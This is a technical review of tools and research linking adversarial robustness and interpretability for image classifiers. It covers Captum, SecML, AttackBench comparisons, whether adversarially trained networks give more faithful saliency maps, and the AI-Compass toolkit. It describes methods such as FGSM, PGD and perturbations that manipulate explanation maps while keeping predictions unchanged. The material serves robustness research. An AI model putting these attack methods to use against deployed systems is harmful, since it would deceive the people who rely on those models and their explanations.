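Many explanation methods do more than read values. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, passes the model's output score backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, 3 and 4, with weights 2 and 1. The first contributes 6 to the neuron's total and the second contributes 4. If the neuron receives a relevance of 5 from the layers above, the simplest LRP rule splits it in proportion to these contributions, passing 3 to the first input and 2 to the second. Ordinary backpropagation would instead multiply the incoming gradient by the weights, 2 and 1, whatever the inputs were. To apply LRP, a program must therefore replace the framework's backward calculation with its own. It needs each layer's type, weights and inputs, and different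 types of layer may need different rules.

ART's wrapper can't provide this, because it returns only finished gradients. Developers of LRP software therefore wrote their tools for particular frameworks. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes an early toolbox for Caffe, with versions for Matlab and plain Python, and two later toolboxes, DeepExplain and iNNvestigate, for Keras on TensorFlow. By the time of that review, researchers were moving to PyTorch.

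Grad-CAM can keep the ordinary backward calculation, but it has to record what passes through a chosen layer. In PyTorch, a tester can do this by attaching a hook, a piece of recording code, to part of a finished model. In Keras, the usual approach is to build a second model that also returns the layer's output. Layer names also differ between the frameworks. The last convolutional stage of ResNet50 is `layer4` in PyTorch's standard version, and its output is `conv5_block3_out` in the Keras version. A person can look these up, but a tool meant to work on any model has to find the right layer automatically or ask the user.

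Most explanation libraries therefore began with one framework. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes a PyTorch library with separate methods for scoring input features, individual neurons and whole layers. InterpretDL serves PaddlePaddle, Baidu's framework. Xplique was built for TensorFlow, although *Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) reports that the library also connects to PyTorch, scikit-learn and Theano. All three libraries include integrated gradients, which could have run on a common wrapper.

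### Captum's own robustness tests

Captum, usually listed as an interpretability library, also contains attacks. Meta AI (2021) announced tools for evaluating robustness with version 0.4. Captum's *Robustness* documentation covers FGSM, PGD and two general testing tools. AttackComparator measures a model's performance under any set of attacks or ordinary image changes. MinParamPerturbation increases one setting of an attack, such as the strength of a blur, until the model makes a mistake.

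A tutorial from Captum applies them to a small network trained on CIFAR10. The accuracy figures below come from the first 505 test images.

| Change to the image | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2% |
| Slight blur | 52.1% |
| Random rotation of up to 30 degrees, average of 100 attempts | 48.6% |
| Random rotation, worst of 100 attempts | 7.5% |
| FGSM | 3.0% |

The network is already weak, and the FGSM limit is more than twice the 8/255 that researchers often use, so the 3% result is poor evidence about modern models. The two rotation rows are more informative. An average rotation lowers accuracy by less than 9 percentage points, but the worst of 100 rotations lowers it almost as much as FGSM does. Whether a tester reports the average or the worst case can affect the result more than the choice of attack.

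The tutorial then combines an attribution with a robustness test. It divides a picture of a truck into 64 squares of 16 pixels each and ranks them by how much the network's truck score falls when Captum blanks out each one. MinParamPerturbation then removes the squares in that order, starting with the largest drop, until the network's prediction changes. In the tutorial's example, the prediction changes from truck to frog after 304 of the 1,024 pixels are removed.

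This pixel count is close to the deletion score, but it gives the point at which the label changes instead of an average over the whole curve. That makes it easier to use for estimating how much of the "important" area an obstruction would have to cover. The count depends on how the pixels are ranked, and a better ranking might change the label after fewer pixels.

The example has two flaws that a tester should avoid copying. The code removes one more square than it reports, so the true count is 320 pixels. It also blanks squares inconsistently. The scoring step sets them to zero, which is mid-grey after the image has been rescaled, while the removal step turns them black. A square that matters when it goes grey may matter less when it goes black. Neither step fails or gives a warning, and the final number looks reasonable.

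Captum therefore meets the definition of a unified tool, at least for PyTorch. It has only two built-in adversarial attacks, though AttackComparator accepts others. The combined test doesn't need both parts to be in one package, because the tester writes the removal step as a short function, which could use attributions from any library. Captum saves the tester the work of converting data and writing the search.

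### SecML combined the tests, and SecML-Torch dropped the explanations

Researchers who work on attacks, mostly at the University of Cagliari, developed SecML and planned for explanations from the start. *secml* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2019) describes a Python library with one package for attacks and another for explanations. The explanation methods include integrated gradients and a method that finds the training examples with the most influence on a decision. The latter is useful against poisoning, where an attacker has tampered with the training data.

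SecML separates the goal of an attack from the solver used to achieve it, so a tester can switch from a white-box to a black-box attack by replacing a gradient-based solver with a gradient-free one. SecML also wraps attacks from other libraries, including Foolbox and CleverHans, which lets CleverHans attacks written in TensorFlow run on PyTorch models. It records the loss at each step, which helps the tester see whether an attack failed because the model was robust or because the search stopped too early.

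The main demonstration uses a photograph of a race car and ResNet-18, a network trained on ImageNet. Pintor and colleagues use three attacks to make the network classify the car as a tiger. Two change the whole image slightly, and the third can change only the licence plate, but by any amount. They use integrated gradients to find the pixels that most support "tiger" in the third image, and the highest scores lie around the plate.

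They present this as a sign that explanations can reveal tampering, but the evidence is one image, and they don't report how often the same method would highlight an untouched licence plate. An attacker who spreads the change over the whole image would also leave no such patch to find.

The demonstration suggests a more useful experiment. Explanations normally have no correct answer to check them against, but a patch attack comes close to providing one. Only the plate's pixels changed, so they must have caused the switch from race car to tiger. A tester could attack patches in many images and count how often each explanation method finds the patch.

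The result of such a test depends on the baseline. If the original photograph is the baseline for integrated gradients, every pixel outside the plate scores exactly zero because it hasn't changed, so the method passes automatically. With a black baseline, the method can fail, but some of the credit given to pixels outside the plate may be correct, because the attributions then account for the difference between a tiger and a black image. Pintor and colleagues didn't run this experiment. It requires an attack and an explanation on the same model, though the two could come from different libraries.

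SecML's successor, SecML-Torch (2024), doesn't include the explanation package. Its documentation lists eight packages, for attacks, data, image manipulations, metrics, models, optimisation, tracking and utilities. The feature list for version 1.4 includes attacks, poisoning, robustness metrics and tools for debugging attacks, but not explanations. The older SecML documentation still describes the explanation package.

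SecML-Torch also supports a narrower range of models. It is for PyTorch, while SecML handled scikit-learn classifiers, such as support vector machines, as well as PyTorch neural networks. The developers kept the robustness tests but left out the explanation methods, and their documentation gives no reason. PyTorch users already had Captum, so the developers may have thought a second set of explanation methods wasn't worth maintaining.

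### The same attack in different libraries

Rauber and colleagues warned in 2017 that implementations of the same attack often differ in their details. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of these differences in *AttackBench*. They collected 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks from six libraries and the original researchers' code, then ran them on five CIFAR10 models and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models.

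Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward passes (predictions) and backward passes (gradients) combined per image, which AttackBench counts with hooks on the model. Once an attack reaches the limit, the hooks return a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't improve its result. AttackBench also keeps the best adversarial example each attack finds, because some implementations return the last one they tried even if an earlier one was better.

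The score, called optimality, compares an attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. Cinà and colleagues plot the model's accuracy against the permitted size of the perturbation. Let $A_i$ be the area under this curve for attack $i$, and $A^*$ the area when they take the smallest successful perturbation from all the attacks together. If $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the size at which the combined attacks bring accuracy to zero, the optimality on that model is

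$$\xi_i = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_i}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

For example, suppose a model has perfect accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ is 1. If the combined attacks lower its accuracy in a straight line from 1 to 0, then $A^*$ is 0.5. A weaker attack that lowers accuracy in a straight line from 1 to 0.6 has an area of 0.8, so its optimality is (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.5), or 40%. The scores below are averages over the models for each dataset.

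| Attack and limit on the perturbation | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, $\ell_1$, CIFAR10 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 26% |
| APGD, $\ell_\infty$, CIFAR10 | Original code and Adversarial Library, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| EAD, $\ell_1$, CIFAR10 | Foolbox, 70% | ART, 53.3% |
| APGD, $\ell_2$, ImageNet | Adversarial Library, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| APGD, $\ell_\infty$, ImageNet | Adversarial Library, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |

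APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and EAD is an attack that tends to change few pixels. The $\ell_1$ limit applies to the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and the $\ell_2$ limit to the square root of the sum of their squares.

The large gap in the first row arises because ART starts APGD from five random points by default, while the original code starts from one. APGD is designed for a fixed $\varepsilon$, so AttackBench has to run it repeatedly to find the smallest $\varepsilon$ that works. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they use up the limited number of passes before ART's version reaches the smaller values. A tester who runs ART's APGD once at a fixed $\varepsilon$, with plenty of computing time, may see no such gap. The 26% is therefore a good reason to be careful with ART's defaults when passes are limited, but weak evidence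 that its code is wrong.

The last two rows show that the original code isn't always the best choice. Cinà and colleagues point to the loss function, since Adversarial Library and the original code use different ones by default. Nicolae and colleagues also made deliberate changes in ART, so the name of an attack doesn't fully specify the test. Their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradient descent with a search for the step size, where the original used the Adam optimiser, and their $\ell_\infty$ version follows a simpler procedure than the original.

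Some implementations contained errors. One attack in Foolbox crashed during its projection step, and a version of DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library failed on certain labels. A weak attack is harder to notice than a crash because it can still have a high success rate if the perturbation is large enough. In the $\ell_1$ test, ART's APGD succeeded on 98.8% of images with no limit on perturbation size, despite its low optimality.

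Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but the two groups they describe, of 510 and 140 experiments, add up to 650. The comparisons between implementations don't depend on the total.

Changing libraries can change a model's apparent robustness more than changing the model would. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) add that a certificate based on a weak attack may be worthless, and they mention the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be robust. Unified tools inherit this problem from the attacks they include. Their reports should give the library, its version, the loss function, and the number of restarts and steps, along with the attack success rate.

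### Frameworks in 2026

Supporting many frameworks takes continual work, because old frameworks are abandoned and new ones appear. For neural networks, Nicolae and colleagues list support for TensorFlow 1 and 2, Keras, PyTorch and MXNet, which the Apache Software Foundation retired in 2023. Foolbox originally supported six frameworks, including Theano and Lasagne, which depended on Theano. Theano's main developers announced the end of their work in 2017, the year the Foolbox paper appeared. A 2020 rewrite of Foolbox supports PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX.

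Keras 3 lets a developer write a model once and run it on TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch. This helps a tester whose tool supports only one of the three, as long as the model uses only Keras's own operations. It doesn't make old testing tools portable if they call TensorFlow directly, as DeepXplore does.

Tools for language models now have less need to support several frameworks. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library, dropped TensorFlow and JAX in version 5 and kept PyTorch. A new tool that supports only PyTorch can therefore work with most openly available language models. The rAI-toolbox already supported only PyTorch before this change. Organisations with older TensorFlow models still need another option.

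One option is to convert the model to ONNX, a file format that stores a model as a graph of standard operations and its weights. A successful conversion preserves the predictions, apart from small rounding differences, so query attacks, RISE and the insertion and deletion scores should still work. The standard software for running ONNX files normally computes outputs but not gradients, so FGSM, PGD and integrated gradients require converting the model again, into a framework that can compute them.

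Conversion to ONNX most restricts tests that depend on the model's internal structure. The ONNX file doesn't contain the Python objects that PyTorch hooks attach to. Conversion can also rename layers or merge neighbouring ones, such as a convolution and the normalisation step after it. The tester can still read values inside the graph by marking them as extra outputs, but a neuron in a merged layer may not correspond to any single neuron in the original model.

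Rounding can also affect robustness tests. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops just past the point where the label changes, so a tiny numerical difference may change it back. Anyone who attacks a converted copy should therefore test the adversarial examples on the original model before reporting a success rate.

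## Experiments on whether robust models are easier to interpret

The combined tests in Captum and SecML save a tester some work, but either half could come from a separate library. The scientific case for joint testing would be stronger if robustness and interpretability rose and fell together, because a result on one test would then be evidence about the other. In the simplest linear model the link is exact, and much of the research is about how far it holds in deep networks.

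### One gradient for both tests

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by the weights 3 and 4 and adds the results. It predicts one class if the total is positive and another if it is negative. For the input (2, 1), the total is 10. The gradient of the total with respect to the input is (3, 4), whatever the input.

Multiplying each part of the gradient by its input gives attributions of 6 for the first input and 4 for the second. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same attributions.

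The same gradient gives the distance to the decision boundary, where the total is zero and the label changes. Moving the input directly against the gradient lowers the total fastest, by the gradient's length, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, per unit of distance. The boundary is therefore 10/5 = 2 away, at the point (0.8, −0.6). Under a max-norm limit, the attacker can move both inputs by $\varepsilon$ at once. Each unit of $\varepsilon$ then lowers the total by 3 + 4 = 7, so an attack needs an $\varepsilon$ of 10/7, or about 1.43.

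One gradient is therefore enough for both tests, but this doesn't make robust models easier to interpret. If the weights are 4 and −7 instead, the same input gives a total of 1 and attributions of 8 and −7. These attributions are as accurate as before, but the boundary is only 0.12 away. Robustness can also change while the attributions stay the same. If the first model subtracts a constant of 5 (a bias) from its total, the attributions are still 6 and 4, but the distance to the boundary falls from 2 to 1.

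### Cleaner gradients after adversarial training

Interest in whether robust models are easier to interpret grew out of striking pictures in a 2018 paper by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones on MNIST, CIFAR10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to groups of animals. Adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to find the worst permitted version of each image, then adjusts the weights so that the network gets that version right.

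They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels for each network. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and outlines that a person would also consider important, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping.

Tsipras and colleagues also compared adversarial images, letting PGD change them much more than in training. The images made to fool robust networks often looked like real members of another class, while those made to fool ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals.

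On CIFAR10, adversarial training with changes limited to 4/255 raised accuracy under attack from 0.08% to 57.79% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 92.20% to 86.54%. Tsipras and colleagues explain this trade-off with an artificial dataset in which one feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time and a great many others are each weakly correlated with the label. A classifier can exceed 99% accuracy by averaging the weak features, but an attacker can reverse all their correlations with changes too small to affect the strong feature. They prove that a classifier with an error rate of $\delta$ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under this attack, so one with 99% ordinary accuracy can get at most 19%.

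A robust classifier for this dataset has to rely on the one strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. This may be why the gradients of robust networks look cleaner, since a network that ignores thousands of faint pixel patterns has fewer of them in its gradient.

Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments "only exploratory", and they didn't measure faithfulness. An ordinary network's gradient may look noisy, but it is just as correct a derivative as a robust network's. If the network responds to pixels scattered all over the image, a noisy map is accurate. The pictures are good evidence that adversarial training changes which pixels a network responds to, but they can't show that the explanation method has become more accurate.

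*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial theory of the cleaner maps. In the linear model, a max-norm attacker lowers the total by $\varepsilon(|3|+|4|)$, so training against that attacker penalises the sum of the absolute weights. A weight then has to reduce the training loss by more than it adds to the penalty, and training tends to push the weakest weights to exactly zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, where the penalty falls on the sum of the absolute values in the input gradient.

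The proof applies in the limit as the data and the number of neurons grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and to a training objective that closely resembles adversarial training. It also depends on the max norm. Bounding the perturbation's Euclidean length instead would penalise the gradient's Euclidean length, which doesn't favour zeros in the same way. How sparse the map looks therefore depends partly on which attacks the developer trained against.

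### Alignment between the gradient and the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to turn the visual impression into a number. They define the alignment between an image $x$ and the gradient of its class score $\Psi$ as

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\lVert\nabla\Psi(x)\rVert}$$

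The numerator is the sum of each pixel times its part of the gradient, with the sign dropped. In the linear example without a bias, the alignment is 10/5 = 2, which equals the distance to the boundary. A linear model without a bias is therefore more robust on an image when its gradient resembles that image more closely. With the bias of −5, the alignment is still 2 but the distance is 1.

The argument partly extends beyond linear models. In a network without biases built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, doubling the image doubles every score. Each score equals the image multiplied by the gradient, as in the linear case. Etmann and colleagues show that a version of alignment, based on the difference between the two closest classes, equals an estimate of the distance to the boundary. Real networks have biases, which add a term that the alignment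 does not include.

To see how much this matters, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned ResNet50 on ImageNet with seven settings. To make the networks more robust, they penalised large gradients of the loss instead of using adversarial training, and varied the strength of the penalty. They then attacked 1,000 images per network with three methods from Foolbox.

On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose at first but levelled off once the median distance reached about 2.4. Around the same point, the linear part of the score fell from nearly all of the score to less than half.

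The results for individual images are less encouraging. On MNIST, images with higher alignment were also further from the decision boundary, but on ImageNet none of the networks showed a visible correlation between the two. An average over a thousand other images doesn't help much when a user wants to know why a network misclassified a particular photograph.

Even the average is weaker evidence than it looks. For the ImageNet networks, the sum inside the absolute value had a median of roughly zero, so it was negative for about half the images. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that the median alignment can therefore rise just because these sums spread further from zero in both directions.

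Alignment is also a doubtful measure of interpretability. A gradient that exactly copied the photograph would have the highest possible alignment but wouldn't show which parts mattered. On MNIST the black background has a pixel value of zero, so it adds nothing to the numerator. If a network recognises a 3 partly by the gaps on its left side, which an 8 doesn't have, highlighting those gaps in the gradient doesn't increase the alignment. Etmann and colleagues warn against treating alignment and interpretability as the same thing, though they expect the two to rise together on most kinds of image.

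### The duality of explanations and counterexamples

A more exact link exists for rule-based explanations. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, NeurIPS 2019) defines an explanation of a prediction as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees it. Any input with those values gets that prediction, whatever its other features are, and dropping any value from the set removes the guarantee. A counterexample is a minimal set of values that guarantees a different prediction.

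Their example is a model that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table. There are two explanations for "will wait":

- The restaurant has some customers but isn't full, and the estimated wait is no more than 60 minutes.
- It is a weekend, the restaurant isn't expensive, and the estimated wait is no more than 60 minutes.

There are also three counterexamples. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Here are the features on which they clash:

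| Counterexample | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not a weekend; empty or full | Number of customers | Weekend |
| Wait of over 60 minutes | Wait | Wait |
| Empty or full; expensive | Number of customers | Price |

An explanation and a counterexample must clash somewhere, because otherwise some evening would satisfy both, and the model would have to predict both that the customer waits and that the customer leaves.

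This means that anyone with the full list of counterexamples can work out all the explanations, and the reverse. Ignatiev and colleagues use it in a search that finds both:

1. Propose the smallest set of feature values that clashes with every counterexample found so far.
2. Ask a solver whether this set guarantees the prediction. If it does, save it as an explanation.
3. If it doesn't, the solver returns an input that gets a different prediction. Drop values from that input for as long as the different prediction remains certain, and save what is left as a counterexample.
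4. Go back to step 1 until no new set remains.

A counterexample also leads to an adversarial example. Changing only the features specified by the counterexample closest to the original input turns that input into an adversarial example. For an expensive restaurant with some customers and a short wait on a weekday, filling the restaurant or making the wait longer than an hour is enough.

The search is hard to scale because the solver's problems are NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially. Ignatiev and colleagues tried the search on small networks that tell a handwritten 5 from a 6. They reduced the images to pure black and white and let only a few pixels vary, a patch of 20 in the image of the 5 and 7 in the image of the 6.

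For the 5, they found 20 explanations of one pixel each. With the rest of the image fixed, making any one of these pixels black guaranteed the label "5". Only making the whole patch white contradicts all 20, and this was the single counterexample, which the network labelled "6".

These explanations cover the whole model or, in the digit test, every setting of the patch. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes this result from a second duality for a single prediction. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) adds a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far the features can move. An explanation is then a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, rule out any adversarial example within $\varepsilon$. Its counterpart, a contrastive explanation, is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction when free to move. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations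 on Demand* (2024) also links the existence of contrastive explanations to that of adversarial examples.

In the linear example, with weights (3, 4), input (2, 1) and a total of 10, the explanations depend on $\varepsilon$ as follows:

| Max-norm limit | Smallest sets that can change the label | Explanation: what must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, since moving both lowers the total by only 7 | Nothing |
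| 2 | Both inputs together, which lower it by 14 | Either input |
| 3 | The second input alone, which lowers it by 12 | The second input |

One calculation now gives both the robustness result and the explanation. But at $\varepsilon=1$, where the model is robust, the explanation is empty. This is correct, because no input needs to stay fixed, but it doesn't show that the first input contributes more than the second. By this definition, a more robust prediction has a shorter explanation, but not necessarily a more informative one.

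The duality is a good reason to combine the two tests in a solver-based tool for small models. It doesn't apply to heat maps from integrated gradients or Grad-CAM, which come with no guarantee about what happens when pixels change.

### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

If robustness and interpretability rose and fell together in ordinary deep networks, an image whose label survives a small change should also keep roughly the same explanation. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that it often doesn't. They looked for a small perturbation $\delta$ that changes the attributions as much as possible while the label stays the same:

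$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{such that the predicted label is unchanged}$$

Here $I$ is the attribution map and $D$ measures the difference between two maps. The search works like PGD but has a different goal. One version lowers the scores of the 1,000 most important pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third moves the attribution to a chosen region. In one case, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

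They tested 512 ImageNet images on a small network called SqueezeNet, using plain gradients, integrated gradients and a relative of LRP called DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack. Even random noise of size 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after. The maps would look less fragile to a user than this figure suggests, because the noise had little effect on their overall shape. The deliberate attacks did much more damage.

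Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses such a map to decide where to take a biopsy. Even if the diagnosis is correct and no attack can change it, an invisible change to the scan could alter the map and lead the doctor to biopsy the wrong place.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. For a network $g$ and an explanation method $h$, they adjusted the image $x_{\text{adv}}$ to minimise

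$$\lVert h(x_{\text{adv}})-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x_{\text{adv}})-g(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target map $h^t$, and the second keeps all the class probabilities close to their original values, rather than preserving only the predicted label. The weight $\gamma$ balances the two terms. Optimizing them together could give a photograph of a dog the explanation map of a cat.

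They ran this on the VGG-16 network with six explanation methods, including integrated gradients and LRP, using 100 images for each method. The network's label for every image stayed the same, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the images looked almost unchanged. A robustness test that only counts wrong labels would record no failures on these images.

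The reason is the curvature of the network's output. All the images that get exactly the same score as the original form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient in a new direction without changing the score. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the normalised gradient is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. A linear model's surface is flat, so its gradient can't change.

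For 1,000 CIFAR10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues also measured the angle between the change that most affects the explanation and the change that most affects the prediction. The two directions were often close to perpendicular, so an attack on the label can miss the weakness in the explanation. Testers who care about both need to attack each separately.

Many pairs of separate tools can't run this test either. The attacker has to differentiate the explanation, which for these methods means taking the gradient of a gradient. ART's wrapper returns gradients as finished arrays, so the framework can't trace how they depend on the image. The attack and the explanation have to run inside the same framework. Even then, the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, so both groups had to replace the ReLU units with a smooth approximation during the search. They then tested the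 altered images on the original network.

Dombrowski and colleagues suggest the same smoothing as a defence. The network still makes its prediction with ReLU units, but the explanation comes from a smoothed copy. This restored the original maps for all six methods and made new attacks harder. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, typically needs 10 to 50. However, the map now describes the smoothed copy, so a tester should still check that it is faithful to the network that makes the predictions.

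Stability and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient map is correct both before and after the attack, because the network is sensitive to different pixels in the two images. The map is unstable but faithful to what it is meant to measure. A tool that returned the same heat map for every photograph would be perfectly stable but useless. The linear model with weights 4 and −7 has an exact gradient that never changes, but its predictions are fragile. A single score for "robust explanations" could therefore refer to the stability of the explanations, their faithfulness, or the robustness of the model's predictions.

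### Whether the maps are more faithful or only cleaner

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence. They trained networks with and without adversarial training on CIFAR10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and ImageNette (ten easy classes from ImageNet), then compared the networks' saliency maps on 1,000 test images from each dataset.

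They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, a metric related to the deletion score and designed to keep images realistic when important pixels are removed. A higher ROAD score is better.

| Measure, without → with adversarial training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNette |
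|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 89.9% → 79.9% | 90.9% → 80.5% | 96.3% → 70.8% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 9.5% → 67.7% | 4.8% → 54.3% | 1.6% → 12.2% |
| Sparsity, plain gradients | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Faithfulness, plain gradients | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| Faithfulness, integrated gradients | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

The maps became sparser in every case. Faithfulness rose in three of the six comparisons, fell by 0.01 in two and didn't change in one. Bhusal and colleagues say that adversarially trained models typically score higher, which is a generous reading of these results. Sparsity rose most on Fashion-MNIST, where faithfulness didn't improve, so a sparser map is not reliable evidence of a more faithful one.

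The gains for integrated gradients on CIFAR10 and ImageNette are large enough to take seriously, but it isn't clear that robustness caused them. After adversarial training, the ImageNette network still misclassified almost 88% of attacked images, yet its faithfulness score rose as much as the far more robust CIFAR10 network's. A network also scores better on ROAD if it fails quickly no matter which pixels are removed. Subtracting the score of a random pixel ranking on the same network would show how much of the gain comes from the explanation.

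The results on stability conflict. When Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images, the maps of adversarially trained networks changed less. But relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's outputs, got worse on all three datasets. They conclude that adversarial training makes explanations fluctuate even when the outputs barely move. Part of this result may simply come from the smaller output changes that adversarial training is supposed to produce, since dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio even if the maps are no less stable than before.

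They found that blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training improved both kinds of stability compared with adversarial training alone and kept most of the sparsity. The effect on faithfulness was again mixed. The score rose from 0.13 to 0.19 for plain gradients on ImageNette but fell from 0.31 to 0.28 for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST.

Another metric might have given a different answer. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that ROAD, insertion, deletion and ROAR (which retrains the network after removing pixels) don't agree on which explanation methods are best. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reports that the results of such tests also depend on how many pixels the tester removes at a time and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the correct one.

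Insertion and deletion scores also depend on a network's confidence. If two networks ranked the pixels identically but one gave exactly half the probability of the other on every image, its insertion and deletion scores would both be half as large. That would count as worse on insertion and better on deletion. Adversarial training can change a network's confidence, so it can change these scores without changing the quality of the explanations.

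People prefer the cleaner maps from adversarially trained networks. Bhusal and colleagues showed plain-gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who didn't know which network each map came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary networks and 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. Agreement with "I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 and 3.08, respectively.

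On those two datasets, the faithfulness of plain gradients had changed by −0.01 and +0.03. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that how plausible an explanation seems to people need not match how faithful it is, and the students' ratings fit that warning. The students also put more trust in the networks that were about 10 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images.

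## How AI-Compass combines robustness, interpretability and neuron analysis

The researchers who studied adversarially trained networks needed attacks, attributions and faithfulness scores for the same models, and had to put these together themselves. AI-Compass is an attempt to combine them in one tool. It attacks a network, computes and scores attributions, and removes neurons to test which ones matter.

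*POSTER: ML-Compass* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) outlined the first version of the tool in a three-page paper for a security conference. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues, including the whole original team, expanded the tool and renamed it AI-Compass. They added transfer attacks, insertion and deletion scores, more attribution methods, more ways to remove neurons and a summary chart of the results.

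AI-Compass was evaluated on six networks and three datasets, covering image classification, object detection and text classification. The comparison between two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, is a good test of what the tool can show. Both classified images from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes.

### The case against existing tools

Zhu and colleagues sort earlier tools into those for robustness, interpretability and neuron analysis, and argue that each tool covers only one of these areas. DeepXplore needs access to a network's internals and doesn't explain the errors it finds. InterpretDL and NeuronFair ignore adversarial robustness and often depend on a particular framework. Someone choosing between two models therefore needs several tools and still doesn't learn how robustness, interpretability and individual neurons are related.

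The AI-Compass paper's comparison table lists seven earlier tools: DeepXplore, NeuronFair, DeepGauge, DeepTest, DeepMutation, DeepMutation++ and InterpretDL. It omits ART and Foolbox, which the paper discusses and which would have been the strongest competitors on robustness. Both support white-box and black-box attacks, since ART can attack any Python function that returns predictions and Foolbox gets gradients from several frameworks. Yet the paper presents ART as a source of white-box attacks and Foolbox as a source of black-box ones, and criticizes such tools for suiting only one setting.

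The table also omits SecML and Captum. SecML had attacks and explanations in one library by 2019, and Captum added attacks in 2021, so the 2024 claim that existing tools could test only one of these properties was wrong. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that few if any earlier tools also measured how removing neurons affects both the attacks and the explanations.

### The five modules

| Module | What it does |
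|---|---|
| Basic utility | Measures ordinary performance, including after mutations (small deliberate changes meant to imitate real conditions) |
| Adversarial robustness | Runs white-box attacks and transfer attacks |
| Interpretability | Computes attributions with several methods and gives them insertion and deletion scores |
| Neuron analysis | Prunes the network, which means removing the neurons that seem to matter least |
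| Comprehensive evaluation | Puts the results on a common scale and plots them on a radar chart |

Most of this needs the network's gradients or weights, though the transfer attacks need only the target's outputs.

Running the modules together makes it easier to ensure that the attacks and the attributions use the same copy of the network, the same test images and the same pixel rescaling. With separate tools, a tester can easily mismatch one of these without noticing. But using a single package doesn't guarantee consistency. The blanking in Captum's own tutorial, for example, was inconsistent.

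The modules also have some technical overlap. NAA, one of the transfer attacks that Zhu and colleagues review, uses attributions for hidden neurons to select which of the source network's features to disrupt. Two of the attribution methods, BIG and AGI, use an attack to build the explanation.

### Explanations that start from an adversarial example

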